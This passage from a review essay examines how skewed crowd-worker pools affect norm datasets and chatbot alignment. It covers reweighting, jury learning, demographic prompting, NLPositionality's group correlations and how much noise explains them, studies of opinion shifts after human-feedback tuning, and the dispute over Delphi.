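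One proposed remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the chatbot to serve whichever group is currently worst off, but it first has to learn that group's preferences. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tested it on a task where most people wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it was served roughly as well as the majority. Sharing information between the groups may lower this threshold, but a remedy that depends on people's answers is still unlikely to help a group that hardly takes part in crowd work.

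### Many items from few workers

A model can also pick up the habits of individual workers. This is a risk for Social Chemistry 101, where 137 workers produced 292,000 rules. If one of them often wrote about punctuality, or often called things "tacky", thousands of rules could reflect that habit.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether a language model could recognise crowd workers by their writing, using three collections of sentences and questions. None of the collections was about norms, but like collections of rules of thumb, they consisted of many short texts written by a small group. The researchers trained the model to attribute each item to one of the five most productive workers or to "other". On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, its scores for these five ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect,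 so the workers had evidently left recognisable traces in their writing.

Geva and colleagues then trained models to answer the questions and tested them on items from workers whose writing was not in the training data. In OpenBookQA, a collection of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for all five groups of new workers than in a random test. In the other two collections, it fell in only about half the cases.

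Some workers might just have written harder questions. To check, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a productive worker's items from the test set to the training data. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the rest of that worker's items quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests the model had needed examples of that worker's writing. Accuracy hardly changed in the third collection, MNLI, which was much larger and less dominated by a few workers.

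A few workers can write much of a dataset even when many contribute. OpenBookQA had 84 workers, but one wrote 24% of the items, and the next four wrote between 6.6% and 7.8% each. Kish's formula for effective sample size also applies here, with each worker's share of the items as the weight. Even if the other 79 workers split the remaining items equally, the 84 would be equivalent to no more than about 12 equal contributors.

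Concentration also makes test scores harder to interpret. If researchers randomly split the rules in Social Chemistry 101 into training and test sets, nearly every worker will appear in both. A model could then score well partly because it has learned these workers' habits, and researchers could not tell from the score how well it does on other people's judgements. Geva and colleagues recommend using different workers for the two sets. This would test the model on new workers, but they would still come from the same kind of pool.

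Researchers can also limit how much each person contributes. For *EgoNormia* (2025), a test of whether models understand norms in video clips, 90 American workers completed 3,095 tasks, with a maximum of 200 each, so no worker could supply more than 6.5% of the answers. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022), a collection of rules of thumb for chatbots, reports the makeup of both its workers and their annotations. 25% of the workers leaned conservative, and they wrote 22% of the annotations.

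### Copying under-represented answers

Weights can correct training data as well as survey results. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) do this in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* by copying the answers of under-represented groups. They calculate ordinary post-stratification weights, multiply them all by the same number, and round the results to find how many times each answer should appear.

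In the phone example, workers under 40 have a weight of 0.571 and older workers a weight of 2.0. Multiplying both by 3.5 gives 2 and 7, so each younger worker's answer appears twice and each older worker's seven times. Among 100 workers, this produces 140 younger and 210 older answers, matching the public's proportions, and acceptance falls from 51% to the public's 42%. Rounding the original weights instead would give 1 and 2, and acceptance would fall only to 46%.

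Eckman and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on 3,000 tweets that people had rated for offensive language and hate speech. They invented a population with equal numbers of lenient and strict raters. The lenient raters were 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than the real raters to object to a tweet, and the strict raters were more likely to object by the same amount. They trained models on balanced data, on two sets with too many lenient raters, and on a skewed set corrected by copying ratings.

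The skew showed up in calibration, measured here as the average gap between the model's predicted probability and the share of the original raters who objected. For offensive language, the gap was larger in models trained on skewed data, and it grew as the lenient and strict raters differed more. Copying reduced it to about the level of models trained on balanced data. Accuracy on yes-or-no answers was about the same for all the models, so a developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss a skewed pool. A shift in probabilities changes the answer only when opinion is closely divided.

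Copying raters' answers did not clearly help with hate speech, which the raters had seldom reported. It worked better when Eckman and colleagues looked only at tweets that had split the raters almost evenly. This is encouraging for contested norms, although all the bias in the simulation came from having too many lenient raters. If a pool's older workers are unlike other older people, copying their answers seven times will not correct the error.

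The method also requires knowing which worker gave each answer and which group that worker belongs to. The public version of Social Chemistry 101 doesn't include the workers' traits, so *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) relied on data that the dataset's creators supplied on request. Copying, like other forms of weighting, can't correct the label of a rule that only one worker analysed.

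### Predicting each person's answer

In jury learning, Gordon and colleagues train a model to predict how each rater would judge a new item. The user then decides whose answers should count by choosing a jury. In the phone example, a user could reserve five of 12 seats for people under 40 and seven for older people, which is close to their shares of the public.

The model works much like a film recommendation system. It predicts a rater's answer from the text of the item, the rater's traits and what it has learned from that rater's past answers. To reach a verdict, the software draws 100 juries that fit the user's description, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages. This keeps a few unusual jurors from deciding the result.

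Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people on a toxicity scale from 0 to 4. A standard model's predictions missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding the raters' traits, such as race, gender and politics, reduced the error to 0.81, and also identifying each individual rater reduced it to 0.61. Traits therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement. The error fell most for raters whose ratings the standard model had predicted worst. For Black raters, it fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

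The researchers also asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed the choices of 16 of them. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original data, and the juries changed about 14% of the yes-or-no toxicity decisions. The comments whose classification changed were more divisive than the others. Many moderators deliberately gave more seats to groups that the comments attacked, rather than trying to match the population, so the new decisions weren't necessarily closer to the public's opinion.

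A jury can represent only the people in the dataset. Like weighting, it fails if the older workers are more tolerant of phone calls than other older people, even when the jury has the right number of older members. Jury learning also needs many raters from each group, and a pool of 137 has too few from small groups.

In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) modelled annotators' moral judgements individually. They used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had checked for moral themes such as care, fairness and loyalty. Most tweets had three or four annotations. The researchers added a layer to a language model that adjusts its prediction for each annotator. The simplest version of the layer only records whether someone tends to choose a particular answer, while a more flexible version can also learn how that person interprets different kinds of tweets.

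The average score for predicting an annotator's own answers rose from 62.6 without the layer to 66.8 with the simple version and 72.8 with the flexible one. The disagreements therefore contained consistent personal differences as well as noise. But when Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions for all 23 people into a single label, the flexible version matched the majority labels less well than the ordinary model did. They attribute this to gaps in the data, since some annotators had never seen the same tweets and the model had to guess how people would judge unfamiliar topics.

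This is a problem for anyone who wants to predict the public's view by adding up individual views, because the model that best predicts each person's view may give the least accurate total. Ren and colleagues also didn't know the annotators' backgrounds, so they couldn't give more weight to underrepresented groups.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree and models each group. In its tests, this worked better than either majority labels or a separate model for each person. It might suit the earlier example of shoes in other people's homes, since the two customs would stay separate. But the size of each group shows only how many workers follow a custom, so the developer would still need to find out how common that custom is among the public.

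Developers can also misuse models of individual raters. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns against weighting raters just to predict the majority label better. Raters who disagree most with the majority would then lose influence, and the model could represent minorities even less well than one trained on majority labels.

### Asking a model to answer for a group

When a group is missing from the data, a developer could try prompting a language model to answer as one of its members. This needs no new workers, but it assumes that the model can already predict how the group would answer.

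*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 models whose files are publicly available. The models rated the politeness of emails, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the intimacy of tweets on five-point scales, with and without instructions to answer as someone of a certain gender, age, race or education. The study used a similarity score from 0 to 1 to compare the probabilities a model gave to the five answers with the shares of real group members who chose each one. Most of the human ratings came from Pei and Jurgens's dataset.

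When the models weren't given a demographic profile to answer as, they were generally closest to White, college-educated raters. Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of 11 base models, which developers haven't yet trained to follow instructions. For the 12 instruction-tuned models, which people normally use as chatbots, the average effect was close to zero, but profiles brought the models slightly closer to White raters and men and took them further from Black and Asian raters and women. The largest losses were on offensiveness, where telling a model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.074.

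The models seem to have relied on stereotypes. Occhipinti and colleagues converted the offensiveness ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, Black raters were 0.052 above the overall average, but a Black profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian raters' politeness ratings were below average, but an Asian profile raised the models' ratings.

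These results cover three rating tasks in English, and many of the group distributions came from only a few people per text. Models might do better with norms that their training data describe in detail, such as who pays for a wedding. The most relevant result for the phone example is that age profiles had no clear effect on the instruction-tuned models, so a developer with too few older workers can't count on filling the gap by giving a chatbot an older person's profile.

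## What tests of trained systems have found

Researchers test whose norms a trained system reproduces by having people from different groups judge the same conduct as the system and comparing the answers. A poor match with one group may mean that the system learned a skewed norm, or only that very few people from that group took part. The published comparisons don't always separate the two.

### NLPositionality

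In an early test, *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) collected 11,294 new ratings of 300 items from Social Chemistry 101. The 612 raters, who gave about 18 ratings each, were volunteers from LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. Instead of money, they got to see how their answers compared with those of AI systems and of people like them.

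The researchers chose items that were likely to be subjective, for example because the dataset marked them as controversial. Women gave "telling a woman what to do" an average score of −1.33, which counts as bad, while men gave it −0.38, which counts as okay. A random selection would probably have shown more agreement because it would have included more norms that nobody disputes.

Santy and colleagues averaged each group's ratings of each item and correlated these averages with the labels in Social Chemistry 101, with Delphi's answers (Delphi was trained mostly on that dataset), and with the answers of GPT-4, then a new general-purpose model. The table shows some of the results. The country groups are based on where people had lived longest.

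| Group | Ratings | Dataset | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| College education | 4,489 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
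| High-school education | 2,183 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| White | 3,102 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Asian | 1,160 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Black | 465 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Aged 20–30 | 4,066 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Aged 30–40 | 870 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Aged 60–70 | 204 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Santy and colleagues concluded that the datasets and models they tested align mostly with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. They also found that the datasets tend to match the people who labelled them.

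A correlation shows whether a group ranks the items in the same order as the labels, but it doesn't measure how strict the group is overall. If older people rated every item exactly one point lower than the labels did, their correlation with the labels would still be 1. Groups often differ mainly in where they draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable, so this measure can miss an important kind of skew.

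### How much of the gap is noise

The volunteers were also an opt-in sample. Nearly three-quarters of their ratings, about 28 per item, came from people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries. The roughly 15 Latin Americans provided about one rating per item.

Noise alone lowers a correlation based on so few ratings, as with the small groups of raters in Pei and Jurgens's study. The correlation for Latin Americans could therefore be lower even if, as a group, they agreed with the dataset as much as English speakers did.

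The following calculation is not in the paper, but it uses the paper's figures to estimate the size of this effect. Santy and colleagues report how much the members of each group agreed with one another, using a measure called Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If α is treated as the share of variation in a single rating that reflects the group's common view, then for an average of *k* ratings:

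reliability = *kα* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*α*)

expected correlation = true alignment × √reliability

For English speakers, *k* is about 28 and α is 0.51, which gives a reliability of 0.97 and a true alignment of 0.76/√0.97, or about 0.77. For Latin Americans, *k* is about 1, so the reliability is the same as α, 0.33. If their true alignment were also 0.77, the expected correlation would be 0.77 × √0.33, or about 0.44, which is close to the reported 0.45.

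The next table repeats the calculation for other groups, each time assuming the same true alignment as the largest comparable group.

| Group | Compared with | Ratings per item | α | Expected if equally aligned | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | English-speaking countries | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Protestant Europe | English-speaking countries | 2.4 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
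| Confucian countries | English-speaking countries | 1.8 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Baltic countries | English-speaking countries | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Black | White | 1.6 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Aged 30–40 | Aged 20–30 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Not native English speakers | Native English speakers | 7.2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Noise alone could produce the gaps for Latin Americans, Protestant Europeans, Black participants and people in their thirties, but it doesn't explain every pattern. The Baltic group had the fewest ratings of any country group but reached 0.73. Dividing by the square root of its reliability (α) would give a true alignment of 1.14, which is impossible. Either the α is too low, which is quite possible with so few ratings to compare, or the group's eight or so members happened to agree with the dataset unusually well.

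The clearest sign of a real difference comes from people whose first language wasn't English. As a group they gave about seven ratings per item, enough for a fairly steady average, but their correlation was 0.62 instead of the expected 0.70. They may have different norms, or they may have read some of the short English descriptions differently.

The calculation also assumes that each group's ratings were spread over all 300 items, which is doubtful for the country groups. Santy and colleagues do not mark the Latin American correlation of 0.45 as statistically significant, although a correlation that large over 180 or more items would easily have passed their threshold. If the Latin Americans' 281 ratings covered only about 75 items, each item's average would be more reliable and the expected correlation would be about 0.62. Noise would then account for a little under half of the gap with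 English speakers. Researchers could check how much of the gap is noise by drawing 281 ratings from English speakers, spread across items in the same way, and seeing how far their correlation falls.

GPT-4's similar results aren't independent confirmation, because Santy and colleagues compared the dataset, Delphi and GPT-4 with the same group averages. A noisy Latin American average therefore lowers all three correlations.

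The evidence that datasets match their annotators has a similar weakness. Santy and colleagues point out that the groups most common among the workers behind Social Chemistry 101 all correlate highly with the dataset. But White, college-educated and English-speaking people also gave the most ratings. Women were a majority of the workers, yet their correlation with the dataset was hardly different from men's (0.74 versus 0.73). Age is a better test, because people in their thirties were common among the original workers but scarce among the volunteers. Volunteers in their thirties had a correlation of 0.66, which is lower than that of volunteers in their twenties and almost exactly what would be expected from noise.

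The original workers may still have influenced the labels, because for most rules a single worker's judgement became the label. The correlations can't show how much the workers' age or ethnicity mattered.

### A test on five datasets

The closest published study concerns offensive language. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) combined the hate-speech ratings from NLPositionality with four other datasets, about 220,000 ratings in all, and compared them with the answers of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They did not use NLPositionality's ratings of everyday norms.

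Most gaps between groups appeared in some datasets and disappeared or reversed in others. The models matched women's ratings better than men's in four datasets, and men's better in the fifth. They matched White raters' ratings better than Black raters' in all five, the only gap that was consistent.

Alipour and colleagues then tried to predict whether a model and a person would give exactly the same rating, which avoids noisy group averages because each rating counts separately. Gender and ethnicity explained very little, with a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no improvement over guessing from the overall rate. The pseudo-R² rose to 0.213 when they added how much people disagreed about the text, how readily the rater took offence and how closely the rater agreed with their own group. White raters still matched the models better in the analysis based on gender and ethnicity, so noisy averages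 can't fully explain the gap between Black and White raters.

The groups a model resembles also seem to depend on the dataset. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with individual raters of offensive content. In one dataset, the closest groups varied from model to model. In three others, the models were consistently closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa.

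### Opinions before and after human feedback

Santy and colleagues tested finished systems, so they couldn't tell at which stage of training a skew arose. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues came closer to telling, because they tested both base models and models that developers had tuned with human feedback. They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center's surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. The topics ranged from guns to personal relationships, so the study tested public opinion more than manners.

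Their alignment score compares the whole distribution of answers. For each question, it measures how far one would have to move answers along the scale to turn the model's distribution into the group's:

alignment = average of 1 − (distance moved)/(*N* − 1)

Here *N* is the number of answer options. In the earlier example of phone calls at the table, 51% of workers and 42% of the public accept such calls. The distance is 0.09 and *N* is 2, so the workers' alignment with the public is 0.91.

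The base models were closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-tuned models were closer to liberals and to people with high incomes and more education. The table shows the scores for davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, a later tuned model.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
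| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model matched every one of these groups, including liberals and the rich, less well than the base model did, though the loss was smaller for some groups than for others. One reason for the worse match is that the tuned model often put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. If liberals split 60 to 40 on a question, a model that always gives their majority answer matches most of them but misrepresents the group because it leaves out the other 40%.

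The shift is consistent with the demographics OpenAI reported for the people who gave feedback for InstructGPT, an earlier research model. They were mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or over. But Santurkar and colleagues warn that OpenAI had not made public the feedback used for its commercial models or who provided it, so the resemblance doesn't show that the workers caused the shift.

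They also found that all the models represented people aged 65 and over poorly, including the base models, which had received no feedback from workers. The shortage of older workers therefore can't be the original cause of that gap, though it may not have helped close it. A feedback-tuned model from AI21 Labs still resembled the company's base models, so feedback doesn't always produce the shift that OpenAI's models showed.

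### Newer models and everyday norms

More recent models are very good at predicting how Americans on a crowd-work platform will rate ordinary behaviour. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as fiddling with one's phone at a family dinner. They asked each model to estimate the average rating Americans would give, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

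GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the group's average ratings by a mean of 0.68 points, less than the ratings of any of the 555 human participants did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came closer than at least 98% of participants. The comparison favours the models, because they were predicting the average while the participants were giving their own opinions. Someone who thinks singing on a bus is fine isn't mistaken just because most others disagree. Even so, the models clearly contain detailed information about American manners.

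The ratings came from Americans on Prolific, recruited in January 2023 to be balanced on gender, age, politics and education, with about 40 ratings per scenario. The study therefore shows that models can predict the views of a balanced group of crowd workers. It cannot detect a skew that the models and the workers share. If such workers are more relaxed about phones at dinner than other people of the same age and politics, a model that predicted the public perfectly would score worse than one that shared the workers' attitude.

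Comparing models' ratings with people's can detect mistakes that the models share. When one model overestimated how acceptable a behaviour was, the others tended to do so as well, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60. GPT-4.5 rated the acceptability of reading in church at 2.73, but people rated it at 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the participants were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a private activity that might disturb the service. Checking whether several models agreed would not have caught this error.

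The models do much worse at predicting how norms differ between countries. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against the 2025 survey of everyday norms in 90 societies. The models estimated the average rating of 150 scenarios in each society.

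On average, the models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey ratings did. The models also often ranked the societies in the wrong order. For a typical scenario, the correlation across societies between their estimates and the survey ratings was only 0.23 to 0.33. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for the kind of noise that complicates the NLPositionality results, the correlation was still only 0.26 to 0.40. All four models rated behaviour as less appropriate on average than the survey participants did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

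The models captured differences between societies fairly well for kissing and flirting but poorly for talking and reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in sexual behaviour. Asking in the local language helped only a little. Algerians and Saudis gave different answers to an identical Arabic questionnaire, but none of the models reproduced the difference, whether the researchers asked in English or Arabic.

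Most of the survey's participants were students, so the models' answers might have reflected a different population. To check, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about university students in 54 societies. The average correlation with the students' ratings rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was second closest. When Eriksson and colleagues compared these default answers with the survey, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies in closeness. The models' default answers are closer to their own estimates of American norms than to what the American participants reported.

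A single score can also hide instability in a model's answers. Shaw and colleagues found that irrelevant details in the prompt changed the probabilities of models' verdicts on the Norm Bank's situations by about 6 to 48 percentage points on average, depending on the model and on how pleasant the details were. A gap of a few points between groups should therefore hold up across several prompts before anyone attributes it to the training data.

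Tests can compare trained systems with people other than crowd workers. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) used 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme on which three guests advise listeners about problems with neighbours, partners and colleagues. Software extracted each piece of advice from the guests and the models, then checked whether both recommended or rejected the same actions. Guests and models agreed more about neighbours and shared homes than about some other subjects.

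The guests are often celebrities or politicians, and they may avoid controversial opinions on air, so they don't represent Danes either. But they are probably skewed differently from Prolific workers. A model that matched both groups would be better evidence of a widely shared norm than one that matched either group alone.

### Workers, pretraining text and written rules

A chatbot learns norms from at least three sources: a huge body of text during pretraining, people's ratings during later tuning, and rules that its developers write. In one method, Constitutional AI, developers write principles that a model uses to judge replies, so the developers' choices replace many of the workers' judgements.

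Comparing base and tuned models gives some idea of what pretraining contributes. Occhipinti and colleagues found that base models already matched White raters better than Black raters, with an average gap of 0.089 on their similarity scale, compared with 0.047 for models tuned to follow instructions. The people who helped tune these models therefore can't have created the whole gap, and tuning may have reduced it. But the comparison can't separate the workers' effect from that of written rules, because developers may use both during tuning.

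Researchers can isolate the workers' influence by training copies of the same model on different people's ratings of the same texts. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany recruited on Prolific. They trained separate models on feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with the same number of ratings from both groups in each pair.

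The differences were measurable but modest. On scales with changes reported in percentage points, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. White participants' ratings led to scores 4.6 points higher than Black participants', and women's ratings led to toxicity scores 3.5 points lower than men's. The pattern held across seven models.

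How the researchers handled disagreement among raters mattered more than any of these contrasts. With the same raters, training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with no tuning, while training on majority labels reduced it by 15.8, a difference of 8.4 points.

This experiment comes closest to measuring how a skewed pool of raters affects a chatbot, though it tested replies to gender-related prompts rather than everyday norms such as table manners. Ali and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the results, and any skew in its judgements could affect the comparison. Training models on two random halves of the same group's ratings would help show how much of a difference is due to chance.

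The reverse design keeps the ratings the same and changes the pretrained model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two families of language models, Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and training settings. The reward models then scored every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

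The Llama versions favoured words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions favoured words about love and relationships. The researchers found the same difference in the original models before any preference training. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed early in training but did not close. It took around 100,000 or more preferences to largely remove it, and even that many did not close the gap between either family and a third one, Qwen. So two developers who start from different models could buy the same ratings from the same workers and still produce chatbots with different values. However, Christian and colleagues tested single words, which is weak evidence of how a chatbot would judge everyday behaviour such as using a phone at dinner.

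Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, also saved copies of models throughout tuning to see when their answers changed on topics such as immigration and abortion. Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to copy example replies. When they trained one Llama model on a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first tenth of training. The replies in that collection came from GPT-3.5, which tended to stay neutral, so the Llama model was learning to do the same.

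Later training on people's preferences usually had less effect, because the preferred and rejected replies tended to take the same position. If two replies both call it rude to make a phone call at the table, and a worker picks the better-written one, the model doesn't learn the worker's own view of phones. When Bhatia and colleagues paired replies that took different positions, preference training could change the model's values. A skewed pool of raters is therefore most likely to matter when the raters choose between replies that take different positions on the norm.

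None of these three experiments varied the developers' written rules. A fuller design could combine two pretrained models, two groups of raters and two sets of rules to produce eight versions, then compare each version's answers about the same everyday norms with those of a random sample of the public. The average difference between versions with different raters would show the raters' influence, and similar comparisons would show the influence of pretraining and the rules. The design would also show whether these three factors interact. For example, the raters' age may make little difference if the rules already state that phones at dinner are rude and raters have to apply them.

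## Whether a representative sample would give the right norms

If every adult in the country carefully and honestly answered a survey about everyday conduct, there would be no selection bias and no need for weights. The researcher would know exactly how many people object to phones at dinner, but would still have to decide whether anyone ought to do as the majority wishes.

### What people approve of and what is right

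"Most people think it is rude to make phone calls at the table" describes a norm, while "don't make phone calls at the table" prescribes one. In a 2022 revision of the Delphi paper, Jiang and colleagues draw the same distinction and acknowledge that what people accept can be harmful. Their example is smoking in enclosed spaces, which was once normal in much of the world. A perfect survey then would have described public opinion correctly, but a restaurant owner who relied on it would have let smokers harm other customers.

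The gap between what a survey finds and what people should do is probably smaller for most manners than for smoking. Jumping a queue is unfair largely because everyone else is following the rule, so if people expect queuing, that is itself a good reason to queue. But smoke damages people's lungs whatever they think of it. When the main harm in breaking a norm is that it disappoints other people's expectations, a survey therefore comes closest to showing what people should do.

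Approval can also depend on habit. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to say an action should be avoided if they believe most others try to avoid it. Some of the disapproval in a survey may therefore reflect only what people are used to seeing.

### The dispute over Delphi

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that better data could not fix a system like Delphi. An earlier version, *A Word on Machine Ethics*, appeared in 2021, soon after Delphi's release. The researchers grant for the sake of argument that a collection of judgements might be representative, in which case it could help describe a population's views, as surveys do. But they consider any answer such as "it's rude" a prescription, because it ranks one way of behaving below another.

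Talat and colleagues object to averaging people's moral judgements. In a well-known contest, people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close to the true weight. They say this works because an ox has a weight that anyone can check, while moral questions have no such answer. They point to prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. A model trained on typical judgements there could learn that discrimination is acceptable.

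Their third argument is about how norms change. People came to reject slavery because some of them argued against the accepted view. A model that stores the average view at one moment leaves no room for such arguments, and Talat and colleagues call the result "populism without democracy".

Jiang and colleagues reply that people can report moral beliefs without endorsing them. The World Values Survey has published people's moral views by country since 1981, and its organisers don't tell readers to adopt them. Jiang and colleagues say Delphi's answers can be read the same way, but they don't offer the further argument needed to treat those answers as correct.

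The comparison with a survey is only partly convincing. A survey reports what share of people in a particular country gave an answer, whereas Delphi outputs "it's rude" with no indication of who thinks so. The public demonstration received more than four million queries. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the website gained a disclaimer within days and later added terms that visitors had to accept. These warnings may have helped visitors, but they don't reach people affected by software that uses Delphi's answers automatically. In the 2025 journal version, Jiang and colleagues describe using Delphi to choose the most considerate sentences for a story, and mention other researchers who used it to steer characters in a game. In both cases Delphi's answers help decide what happens, so they work as prescriptions even if its developers only meant to describe people's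 views.

Jiang and colleagues discuss averaging people's moral judgements without taking a position on whether moral truths exist. They note that someone who believes in them could compare this to averaging guesses about the number of marbles in a jar, while someone who doesn't could treat the judgements as raw material for building a morality. But even if moral truths exist, averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person, so a prejudice most people share would remain.

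The two sides also disagree about whether conflicting judgements are a problem. Talat and colleagues argue that diverse views are useful for describing people but can't be combined into a consistent moral system. Jiang and colleagues answer that philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and revise them until they fit together, a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. This is a good defence of the data as a starting point, but Jiang and colleagues agree that Delphi's judgements haven't been revised this way. For example, Delphi labels practising the drums okay at 12:15 but rude at 12:30.

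Rawls held that moral theory must work "from both ends", with general principles correcting common opinion. In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi against 38 statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, each applied to 213 groups of people. Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases, most often for groups such as poor or homeless people. They then trained a new version of Delphi with extra judgements on topics such as race and gender, which lowered the failure rate to 0.7%. They also combined Delphi with ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". This raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on difficult, morally charged questions from the public and lowered it by 2 points on the Norm Bank.

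These corrections depend on principles that the researchers chose, so a larger or more representative sample couldn't have supplied them. The principles also settle few questions of manners. A human-rights principle can rule out refusing to serve a Roma customer, but it can't determine whether using a phone at dinner is rude.

The journal version cites Talat and colleagues when discussing the view that moral disagreement makes this kind of research hopeless. It responds with evidence that people in different societies agree on many moral questions. This evidence doesn't answer the objection about the Roma, which is that most people may agree and be wrong. In practice, the two sides are closer than the argument suggests, since Jiang and colleagues write that Delphi is not ready to guide everyday ethical decisions.

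Whether such answers would actually slow changes in norms is still uncertain. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose personal AI assistants keep a record of their values. At each step, a person's values move towards those that suit current conditions, at a rate *w*, and back towards the assistant's record, at a rate *α*. Leaving out random changes and the influence of other people, their equations imply that if the record is never updated and conditions change steadily, the person's values end up changing at this fraction of the speed:

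relative speed = *w*/(*w* + *α*)

If *w* is 0.1 and *α* is 0.2, values change only a third as fast as conditions. A norm dataset collected once is like a record that is never updated, except that it stores other people's values instead of the user's. But Tomašev and colleagues assumed the strength of the assistant's influence and did not measure it, so their model shows how norms could become stuck, not that this is happening.

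### Three choices that a sample leaves open

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) argues that developers can't avoid imposing their own values by basing a system's ethics on the combined views of society. Society has no single combined view until someone decides who has standing (whose views count), how to measure those views and how to combine them. Developers can't leave these decisions to the public, since they would first have to decide which members of the public to ask. When American women gained the vote, for example, men made the decision.

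A sample matched to the census assumes an answer to the question of standing, namely that the residents of one country count, and usually only the adults. Several everyday cases show how much this assumption matters:

- **Visitors.** In India, many people consider it unclean to eat with the left hand, which Delphi wrongly labelled normal. To describe this norm, a researcher should ask people in India and leave out tourists, whose opinions would only blur the result. But if a hotel wants a rule for its dining room, a left-handed guest will have to live with it and has a reasonable claim to be heard.
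- **Minorities.** Some observant Muslims and Jews avoid shaking hands with people of the opposite sex. A national sample would include them in proportion, and they would still be outvoted on whether declining a handshake is rude.
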